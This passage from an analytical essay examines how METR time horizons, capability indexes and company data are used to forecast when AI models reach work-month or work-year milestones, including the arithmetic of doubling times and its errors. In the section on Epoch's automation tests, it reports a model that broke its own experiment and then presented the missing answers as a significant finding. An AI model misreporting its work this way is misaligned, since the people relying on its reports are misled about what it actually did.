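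There is some evidence that index-based horizons later ran far too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a horizon of 26.7 hours reconstructed from ECI for the best models on 1 September, apparently at 80% success. METR's November figure for the best public models was almost the same, 27 hours, but at 50% success. With slopes between 0.59 and 1, a 27-hour model has an 80% horizon of about 3 to 7 hours, so the reconstruction would be 4 to 10 times too long. TH2's different tasks may explain part of this. Still, the gap is 2 to 3.3 doublings, and the whole distance from 27 hours to a work month is 2.6. (Naam's own comparison is with company data on delegated work, where the gap is larger still.)

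### METR's own index

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues report a second measure beside the horizon, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which has its own modelling method. If METR builds MCI as Epoch builds ECI, it reduces a model's results to one number without using human times. A task whose length is only a guess can then still help to rank models, because it only has to separate those that pass from those that fail. That would be an improvement on TH2, where the lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates. But the index is not measured in hours, so a forecaster who wanted hours would have to fit it to measured horizons, and would have the same trouble at the top of the range as Donahue had.

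MCI has already been useful for comparison with a very different scale, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times faster.

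MCI and ECI show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR hypothesizes that models also differ in how well they use additional output. Both indexes let a model write at length before it answers, so a model that gets better at using the extra output scores higher even if its loss hardly changes.

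Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Reinforcement learning greatly raised the ECI scores of Anthropic's models but barely changed their pretraining loss. So whether AI progress sped up in early 2026 depends on whether one measures it by ECI or by pretraining loss.

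### Judgement from a few tasks and inside information

By autumn 2026 METR was relying heavily on information from developers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that follows AI research ability. It also had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task with a written report and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

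METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. Neither question is about task length. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks and that it probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain about this. METR based the first conclusion mainly on the speedrun, the questionnaire and an interview.

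The speedrun doesn't saturate as easily as pass-or-fail tasks, because there is usually still some speed to gain. But it is a single optimisation task, like the RE-Bench problems that had moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon so much, and a judgement that relies on one such task is even more sensitive to the result on that task. Anthropic also had the chance to review and edit METR's summaries of all three models, though METR approved the final text.

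METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic provided data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, benchmark scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The public evidence for this is mainly AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI.

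Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise steady pace, though someone looking only at public models could make a case for it.

Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That is a reason to take the wide interval seriously, but the redactions don't show the central estimate is wrong.

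Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, checked the finding against self-reports from Anthropic's staff. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that 2 to 3 times, or 4 to 9 times. Because easy ideas also run out faster, Cotra puts the figure today at perhaps 10 times, and staff report about 12 times. The match is encouraging, but Cotra's figure could easily be much higher or lower, so a fairly wide range of self-reports would have seemed to agree with it.

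The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts the speed-up but questions its cause. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have been late to large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the doubling is a one-time change and doesn't show that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR thinks AI explains most of the acceleration, but its reasons are redacted.

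### Whether the scales have equal steps

The only hour values in this evidence are those METR had already assigned. A lower bound can't exceed the longest task, an index prediction extends a line through models with measured horizons, and METR's judgements mostly compare new models with older ones. Such evidence is better at showing which of two models is stronger than how many hours the stronger one can handle, though the February case shows that even the comparison can be wrong. Estimating the hours requires an assumption about how far apart the models are.

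Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing scale justifies such an assumption. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4 without being 50% better.

ECI has the same problem, though it is less obvious. On a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 1$, the logistic curve equates a rise in score from 27% to 50% with one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% with three. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models. Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a change in how they build benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of AI.

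The apparent size of a gain in time horizon also depends on the scale used. The increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is larger than all earlier progress when measured in hours, but it is just 1.3 of a great many doublings. We can't tell from the data which scale measures capability.

Agreement between scales does not settle the matter either. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, but not on WeirdML, a benchmark that models take without external tools. Lewis thinks the agreement could come from a shared flaw. Epoch points out that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and companies can train models on the results. If that explains the agreement, the acceleration is real but may not extend to other work.

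The best answer to Lewis is that a milestone forecast needs only a scale on which past progress has been regular and a threshold on that scale, not equal steps of capability. Hours of human work suit this purpose better than index points do, because adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the data doesn't change how long a task takes a person. The logarithm of the horizon has risen fairly steadily with release date, and forecasters can use that regularity without knowing whether each doubling adds the same amount of ability.

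Nguyen and Fithian partly measured how much ability each doubling of the horizon requires. Their curve for converting human time into difficulty is nearly straight above 30 minutes, so each doubling from there to 30 hours has taken about the same gain in ability, at least on their logistic scale. Lewis could object to the logistic scale here as well, but the two most natural ways of measuring progress, by horizon doublings and by gains in ability on that scale, agree over the range that matters for recent models.

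This answer works where METR has tasks and reasonable lengths for them. Above that range, converting index points to hours is a guess, so the answer doesn't support a horizon read off an index there. It also does little to support claims about speed in index points. When Anthropic looked for a bend in its own index in April 2026, the later slope was anywhere from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where it put the break. Saying that the pace of progress has doubled on such a scale assumes that a point at the top is worth as much as a point lower down, and Anthropic had the fewest benchmarks at the top.

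## Whether long test tasks stand for long projects

A horizon in hours is useful to a forecaster only if an hour of test work stands for roughly an hour of the work the milestone involves. This is a fairly safe assumption for short tasks, because a two-hour software fix in a test suite looks much like a two-hour fix at work. It is less safe for month-long tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That reading depends on test tasks standing for real work even when the work takes months or years.

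### What counts as one month-long task

METR does not count work as long if many people could split it up and do it at the same time. Besides the thousand maths problems, it gives the example of a needle-in-a-haystack search through ten million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 667 hours, or four work months, but a hundred people could finish in a day.

By this rule, much AI work contains no long task. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peaks, so much of the total comes from separate jobs running in parallel.

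The rule is harder to apply to ordinary projects, because a month of software work usually has some parts that different people could do and others that have to wait for earlier results. Kwa adds, in his note for METR, that most months-long work involves collaboration, whereas every task in METR's original suite is self-contained. A 200-hour test task therefore resembles an unusual month-long job, one that a newcomer can finish alone from written instructions, with a goal that stays fixed. He also points out that METR has not precisely defined the range of tasks its suite samples, so reasonable ways of extending the suite to longer tasks could give quite different trends.

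Kwa asked whether a model with a three-year horizon would get a manager's feedback or work alone. The answer already makes a large difference at one month. A model with a 27-hour horizon and a logistic curve with a slope between 0.59 and 1 has a 14 to 25% chance of finishing a single 167-hour task alone, and a 67 to 77% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. If the month instead consists of 21 eight-hour pieces, and a manager checks each one and redoes any that failed, the model would do 14 to 16 of the 21 days' work.

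So the same model usually fails at a month's work or does most of it, depending on how the work is arranged. The second figure is generous because it treats each day as a separate test task, while the twelfth day of a real project builds on the previous eleven. It also leaves out the manager's time. Kwa says that working out how much a model speeds up research would require records of how long people spend prompting it, waiting for it and checking its output, which a time horizon doesn't include.

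According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company has reached its milestone of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A forecaster who treated "a few days" as a time horizon would be confusing work done under human direction with work done alone.

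### Equal length, unequal difficulty

Even for work that one person does alone, length accounts for only part of what makes a task hard for a model. In its 2025 paper, METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, which are closer to ordinary paid work.

Success rates drop when people rather than a program grade the work. The tasks and the human times are the same under both kinds of grading, so human grading alone would shorten the model's horizon. A horizon therefore depends on the standard for acceptable work, which people who quote horizons usually don't state.

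SWE-Lancer is a benchmark that OpenAI built from paid freelance software jobs. The price of a job ought to be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa mentions this result and still doesn't know the reason for it. Price may be a poor guide to hours on that platform, in which case the result is weak evidence about horizons. Alternatively, length may not predict difficulty for some kinds of software work, and a horizon for those kinds would mean very little.

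In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that, among METR's own tasks, models did worse on those that cost more to make than on cheaper ones that take people equally long. The extra cost probably reflects the work needed to make a task both realistic and checkable. If so, the finding fits Kwa's explanation of why test results overstate models' real-world performance. Companies train models heavily on problems that a program can grade, and any test that a program can grade could also serve as training material. Cheap tasks are the most likely to resemble what a model has practised. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard.

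Errors in the human times could produce the same pattern. If researchers were more likely to underestimate the length of costly, realistic tasks, models would seem to do badly on tasks that are in fact longer than labeled.

The choice of long tasks could also raise measured horizons. Kwa says METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. If designers choose 200-hour tasks the same way, they will leave out month-long work that looks hopeless for models, and the suite will overstate how well models do on month-long work in general.

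### Work with slow or unclear feedback

The same update includes work that no program can score, such as designing evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These two statements about the design tasks are hard to reconcile unless the bar is somewhat below what METR's staff would use. Either way, the models have improved at the task but have not yet produced anything the staff want. A pass-or-fail measure that required useful output would show no progress over that year.

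Reinforcement learning may explain the weakness. It works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as when a researcher picks a new direction.

The longer a real project is, the longer feedback tends to take. A programmer fixing a bug finds out within minutes whether the fix works. Someone who starts a three-month project often makes the most important decisions in the first week and learns in the third month whether they were right. A long test task may not have this delay. If the task is to rebuild an existing program, as in Epoch AI's MirrorCode, the model can compare its version with the original at any time, even if the whole job would take a person hundreds of hours. Such a task measures whether a model can keep a long piece of work on course when it gets frequent feedback. Month-long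 projects require that ability, but they also require good guesses made long before any feedback arrives.

### Models doing Epoch AI's work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, from graphic design to planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

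The 65% score means that the output met 65% of the points on the grading list, not that 65% of tasks succeeded. The three consider work at that level a failure that an employer would reject or send back. On a pass-or-fail scale like METR's, the result would be close to zero.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and produced a write-up might well have passed this work. In another case, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still made a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Making a chart doesn't take a month,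 so task length can't explain that failure.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's work. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

The standard is strict, and human first drafts probably miss some points too. The set of tasks also makes progress look slower than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making. In February, when Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, the models failed every task. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, the average score will stay well below 100% however much of its work the models take over.

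### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its staff gave to agents, grouped by estimated human effort. A task counted as a success if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in. The table shows the two groups that The Rundown AI reports. Its last two rows come from a logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two success rates with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

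| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, equivalent to doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely changed, because the curve became flatter as the success rate on longer tasks nearly tripled. The 80% figure is also less reliable, because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the table.

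OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. Moving a tenth of all tasks from writing this code to monitoring training runs would raise the overall rate by about five percentage points with no improvement in the models. The change in mix could also have hidden progress, since OpenAI says its researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work, and researchers probably grow more ambitious as the agents get better.

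The 2.2 hours are one twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reports for the best public models, a gap of 3.6 doublings. Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap using 80% horizons.

### Naam's ratios

Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress badly mislead people about what models can do at work. He compares company data with the original *AI 2027* scenario and with horizons that others converted from Epoch's index, ECI. His ratios imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes. The Google figure comes from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

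| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's figure | Multiple of Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, same models on both sides | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

These are gaps of five to seven and a half doublings. Naam adds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the scenario or the extrapolations had predicted, so the gap is widening. The two companies' figures are very close, which makes it less likely that the result comes from one company's grading method, though Google may have modelled its method on OpenAI's.

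He lists three objections from critics, including that ECI may not be the ideal measure. That objection is largely right about the biggest ratios, because they rely on a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, several times what METR's November measurement implies. With METR's figure, the ratio to OpenAI's 12 minutes drops from 133 to between 13 and 34.

A narrower version of this objection makes little difference. It is that ECI may overstate the software ability of OpenAI's models because it also covers mathematics, where they are relatively strong. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and 164 on software. The two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress at the pace Epoch has measured, or around half a doubling of the horizon.

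Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that publish data. That could explain some of the ratios in the last row if the best models on 1 September were Anthropic's, but not the 33 and the 41, which each compare models from a single company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models scored the same on Epoch's test, which gives no sign of a large lead. Anthropic could still have a large lead in unreleased models. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% six months earlier. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude. This estimate can't be converted into a horizon, and Anthropic had most of the best evidence redacted from METR's assessment.

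Some tasks may also be impossible. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but a researcher can ask an agent to do something that can't be done, or that depends on a file the agent can't open. If a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's data were like this, the best possible success rate would be 80%. The October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 58% and 44%, which imply a 50% horizon of 4.1 hours and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. That 80% horizon is nearly three times as long as the estimate that includes impossible tasks. Impossible tasks therefore do lower the measured horizons, especially the 80% horizon, but even a large share of them accounts for only about one and a half doublings.

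An 80% horizon can also be very short for workers who are plainly capable of much longer tasks. On the curve METR fitted to its own human baseliners, people succeed at 43% of tasks in the middle of the two-to-four-hour group and 34% in the middle of the four-to-eight-hour group. Their 80% horizon on that curve is about 8 minutes, shorter than either company's figure for its agents. Many baseliners gave up for lack of motivation, so this doesn't mean that people can do only 8 minutes of work reliably.

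The most important difference, which is missing from all three objections, is how the hours are counted. OpenAI counts hours of effort for the work its researchers delegate, and METR counts hours for contractors who are new to the work. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's tasks, OpenAI's 2.2 hours would correspond to between 11 and 40 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes 27 hours. The different ways of counting could then explain the whole gap at 50% success. That is an upper limit on the effect, because the comparison covered only a few fixes, and OpenAI's estimates may not assume a researcher who already knows the code.

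This would answer the charge that METR's measurements are wrong, but it doesn't help someone forecasting when models can replace employees. An employee's month of work takes a month for someone who already knows the project. At 5 to 18 contractor hours for each employee hour, that month would correspond to a test task of roughly 800 to 3,000 hours, so the forecaster has to raise the threshold by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. Naam is therefore right that "27 hours" greatly overstates how long a project someone at OpenAI can give an agent to do unsupervised. His argument that the ratios are evidence against the measured trend itself is weaker.

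### A delay or a slower trend

On the more optimistic reading, the time horizon on harder, messier work is a constant fraction of the horizon on the tests. Kinniment and colleagues found similar doubling times on cheaper and costlier tasks, although models did worse on the costlier ones. If real projects behave like the costlier tasks, the horizon on them grows as fast as the published one and reaches every threshold later by the same interval. With a doubling time of four months, the 3.6 doublings between OpenAI's internal horizon and METR's figure would be a delay of 14 months, which is small compared with the disagreements between forecasters.

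The inference is reasonable for software work that takes hours and has a clear result, but it fails if the gap widens over time. Training would be a likely cause, because companies train on what they can check, and Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in fields where work can be checked. METR's comparison doesn't settle whether the gap widens if a program can also score the costlier tasks. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubled every five months, a little slower than every four. Growing from 2.2 hours to a work month takes 6.2 doublings, so each extra month in the doubling time delays that point by about six months.

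The gap may also widen as tasks get longer. A three-month project usually changes its goal partway through and depends on decisions from other teams, while a two-hour job rarely does either. If the gap does widen, the ratio of test hours to real hours measured on short tasks is too small for long ones. Neither OpenAI's data, which stop at eight hours in these figures, nor METR's contractor comparison would show this. Lifland's extreme threshold of 1,200 years allows for it. That threshold implies nearly 5,000 test hours for each real hour, if the few months of real work he had in mind are 500 hours.

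The trend also depends on the success rate required. By the rough curve through OpenAI's success rates, the horizon at 50% success grew quickly from March to October, while the horizon at 80% hardly grew at all. A forecaster whose milestone needs agents to work unsupervised can't assume that the 80% horizon will keep pace with the 50% horizon, even though METR has found similar trends for both on its own tasks. The flattening at 80% may be temporary, or it may come from a fixed share of impossible requests, but seven months of data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

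For work that rests on judgement, there may be no trend to which a delay could be applied. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Models' grades for designing evaluations rose in a year from clearly below the bar to borderline above it, which suggests that they are improving. But two verbal grades do not give a doubling time, and a forecaster who applies the software trend to this work is assuming a trend that METR's tests have not yet been able to measure.

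## Projecting the trend to a milestone: the arithmetic and its errors

Once a forecaster has a current horizon, a threshold and a doubling time, one line of arithmetic gives the date. Let $H_0$ be the best horizon today, $H^*$ the threshold and $D$ the doubling time in months:

$$\text{months to threshold} = D \log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

The logarithm counts the doublings that remain, and each of them takes $D$ months.

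In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. If the trend continues, the best public models would reach a 200-hour horizon, the length of TH2's longest task, in July 2027.

A 200-hour horizon is 2.9 doublings, or 10.4 months, from 27 hours, so the July date implies a start in about September 2026. The trend relates horizons to release dates, so the count starts at the release of the 27-hour model. Counting from 20 November, when METR published the measurement, would make every projected date more than two months too late.

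| Threshold | Doublings above 27 hours | Months at $D$ = 3.6 | Months at $D$ = 2.1 to 4.9 | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 h) | 2.6 | 9.5 | 5.5 to 12.9 | June 2027 |
| TH2's longest task (200 h) | 2.9 | 10.4 | 6.1 to 14.2 | July 2027 |
| Work year (2,000 h) | 6.2 | 22 | 13 to 30 | July 2028 |
| 1,200 work years (2.4 million h) | 16.4 | 59 | 35 to 81 | August 2031 |

The last row is the upper end of Lifland's range. If exponential growth continued at this pace, AI would reach even that threshold in five years, which is a reason to ask how long the pace can last.

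These dates are for 50% success on verifiable tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours probably has an 80% horizon of 3 to 7 hours, so forecasts for 80% success should be 7 to 12 months later, or more if the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. The dates are also for public models. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and a company could reach a milestone internally months before it releases the model.

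### How METR fits the doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line,

$$\log_2 H(t) = a + \frac{t}{D},$$

so the slope is the number of doublings per month and $D$ is its reciprocal. The line uses only models that were the best available when they came out. On TH1 that was 17 of 33 models, and on TH1.1 it was 11 of 14.

The newest model strongly influences the slope because it sits at the end of the line. Its horizon also tends to be the least reliable, since that model is the closest to saturating the suite. If eleven models came out at even intervals over 30 months and the newest one's horizon is a full doubling too high, the fitted doubling time drops from 3.6 months to 3.4. With only five models over 12 months, the same error lowers it from 3.6 months to 2.9.

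METR calculated its January interval for the doubling time with the same kind of resampling it uses for horizon intervals, so the interval doesn't account for errors that all the long tasks share. It also doesn't account for how the choice of models affects the estimate.

Changing the task suite also changes $D$. METR found that horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on TH1 and every 131 days on TH1.1, mainly because the newer suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. A 27-hour horizon would grow to a work month in 14 months at the slower rate and 11 months at the faster one. METR notes that 131 days is inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval reflects the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so they should differ less than the interval allows, which makes this change more significant than it looks.

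### Where the line starts

The starting year affects the projection more than the choice of suite does. The table uses METR's January figures and applies each doubling time to the 27-hour starting point.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Months to a work month (TH1.1) | Months to a work year (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 17 | 40 |
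| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 11 | 27 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 7.7 | 18 |

(METR did not rerun the earliest models on TH1.1, so the 2019 trend in that column borrows their TH1 horizons.)

Changing only the year the trend starts from moves the projected date of a one-work-year time horizon by 22 months. That is more than the 17 months between the dates given by the two ends of METR's November interval for the doubling time. The trend starting in 2019 has a doubling time of 6.4 months, which is outside that interval.

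Starting the trend line in an earlier year includes more models, so one bad horizon estimate shifts the line less, but a later start describes the current pace better if the pace has changed. METR found that the joined trend from 2019 was slightly less straight than the original, which fits a change of pace but doesn't show when it happened. To avoid picking a start year just because it gives a particular forecast, a forecaster needs a reason why growth changed and some idea of whether that reason will last.

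The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January release, suggests that reinforcement learning explains why time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold before. It expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The idea is that a company can quickly multiply its spending on a new kind of training while the total is small, but once that training takes a large share of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

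Growth of ten times a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which is METR's November figure, so the slowdown had not yet shown up in the trend. If it came in September 2027, a year after the starting point, the best horizon would by then be about 270 hours, already longer than a work month. The slowdown would therefore not change when the horizon reached a work month, but it would delay the work year from 22 months after the starting point to 34.

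The acceleration that Epoch AI found is mostly in work that programs can check, so a fast trend that starts in 2024 suits coding milestones better than milestones that depend on research judgement.

### What each error costs in months

Suppose a model's true horizon is smaller than its measured horizon by a factor $f$. This is a placement error, and it delays every date by

$$D \log_2 f$$

months. The distance to the threshold doesn't appear in the expression. A factor of 2.3, the shift that ErnestScribbler found for a shared error in the human times, costs 4.3 months whether the threshold is a work month or a thousand work years. If the true horizon is larger than the measured one, the dates come forward by the same amount.

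Each month of error in the doubling time $D$ shifts the projected date by one month per remaining doubling. METR's interval extends about 1.4 months on either side of 3.6, so the date of a work month is uncertain by nearly 4 months in each direction and the date of a work year by nearly 9. This error equals the error from uncertainty about today's horizon at about three doublings, or 230 hours. The two therefore matter about equally for a work month, while the doubling time matters about twice as much for a work year.

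Uncertainty about the threshold shifts the date by the same formula as a placement error, because the date depends only on the ratio of the two horizons. The factors are far larger, though. A threshold ten times higher adds 3.3 doublings, or 12 months. Converting an employee's hours into contractor hours, at METR's ratios of 5 to 18, adds 8 to 15 months. An error in the slope would shift the date as much as a tenfold uncertainty in the threshold only if the projection spanned more than eight doublings, to a threshold of about 10,000 hours.

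The comparison is rough because 2.1 to 4.9 months is a 95% interval, while the tenfold uncertainty has no probability attached. Still, running more models on more tasks reduces the placement and slope errors but does little to reduce uncertainty about the threshold.

All three errors also shift the projected date by less than they used to, because the estimated doubling time is shorter. At the original seven-month doubling time, a placement error of a factor of 2.3 moved the date by more than 8 months, and a tenfold error in the threshold moved it by nearly two years. Halving the estimated doubling time makes the projected dates earlier and closer together, even though the forecaster knows no more about the threshold.

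### When the error grows with task length

The distinction between placement and slope errors no longer holds if METR's task lengths are wrong by a factor that grows with length. In his note for METR, Kwa relays Tom Cunningham's warning about this kind of error, since most of the longer tasks have only estimated lengths.

Suppose the labels are right for one-hour tasks but double the true length for tasks labelled 27 hours. Time horizons that seemed to grow from 1 hour to 27 hours (4.75 doublings) really grew only to 13.5 hours (3.75 doublings). This growth took the same number of months, so the true doubling time is 4.6 months, not 3.6. A corrected projection therefore starts one doubling lower, and each doubling takes longer.

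| Error in the task lengths | Months to a work month | Months to a work year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 22 |
| All labels twice too long | 13 | 26 |
| Labels right at 1 hour, twice too long at 27 hours | 17 | 33 |
| Labels right at 1 hour, twice too short at 27 hours | 4.8 | 15 |

A factor-of-two error that applies equally to all task lengths shifts the projected date by 3.6 months, whether the threshold is a work month or a work year. If the error affects only the long tasks, the shift is about twice as large for a work month and three times as large for a work year, because the error biases $D$ as well as $H_0$, and both biases move the date in the same direction.

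The error matters most when a forecaster starts the trend line in a recent year to capture the current pace, because the doubling time then depends more heavily on the labels nobody has checked.

It is unclear whether any such error in TH2 makes the projected dates too early or too late. The true dates would be later if researchers overestimated task lengths, and earlier if they tended to underestimate them by overlooking the difficulties in long jobs.

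### The shape of the trend

The calculations so far assume an exponential trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In March 2025, METR compared this trend with a linear one and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a definite date. For models released since 2019, the exponential fitted the data it had then much better than either.

METR also rejects a logistic trend, which starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It points out that nobody can estimate the ceiling from the early part of the curve, since tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates.

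The early part of a growth curve gives little indication of where it will level off. Suppose horizons will level off at 1,000 hours. At 27 hours, the best model would be less than 3% below the exponential, a gap far too small to detect when confidence intervals span a factor of two or more. Models would reach a work-month horizon after 10.3 months instead of 9.5, but would never reach a work-year horizon.

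A curve can bend upwards just as quietly. Suppose each doubling takes $g$ times as long as the one before it. Then $n$ doublings take

$$D\,\frac{1-g^n}{1-g}$$

months, if the next one takes $D$. With $g$ below 1 the horizon becomes infinite after a finite time, which is 36 months for $g = 0.9$ and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
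|---|---|---|---|
| Work month | 8.7 months | 9.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Work year | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1,200 work years | 30 months | 59 months | 137 months |

So the trend's shape hardly changes the projected date for a work-month horizon, shifts the date for a work-year horizon by about half a year in either direction, and matters more than any other factor at Lifland's upper threshold.

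The measured trend doesn't show which column is right. Horizons doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen by 55% over that period, and the TH1.1 doubling times for trends that start in 2019 and 2024 differ by 55%. But the reinforcement-learning explanation implies a single jump to a faster, constant pace around 2024, which would produce much the same two doubling times. Part of the apparent speed-up could also come from stretches of the scale like the flat one that Nguyen and Fithian found, where horizons rise quickly without unusual gains in ability.

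Kwa accepts the argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that matches people at everything would have no finite horizon. The argument doesn't establish when that change begins. It could begin at a horizon of 30 hours or 3,000, and the two cases give very different dates for reaching a horizon of one work year.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model represents this uncertainty about the trend's shape with a parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor." It corresponds to $g$, but the model applies it to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) instead of months. The model then adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

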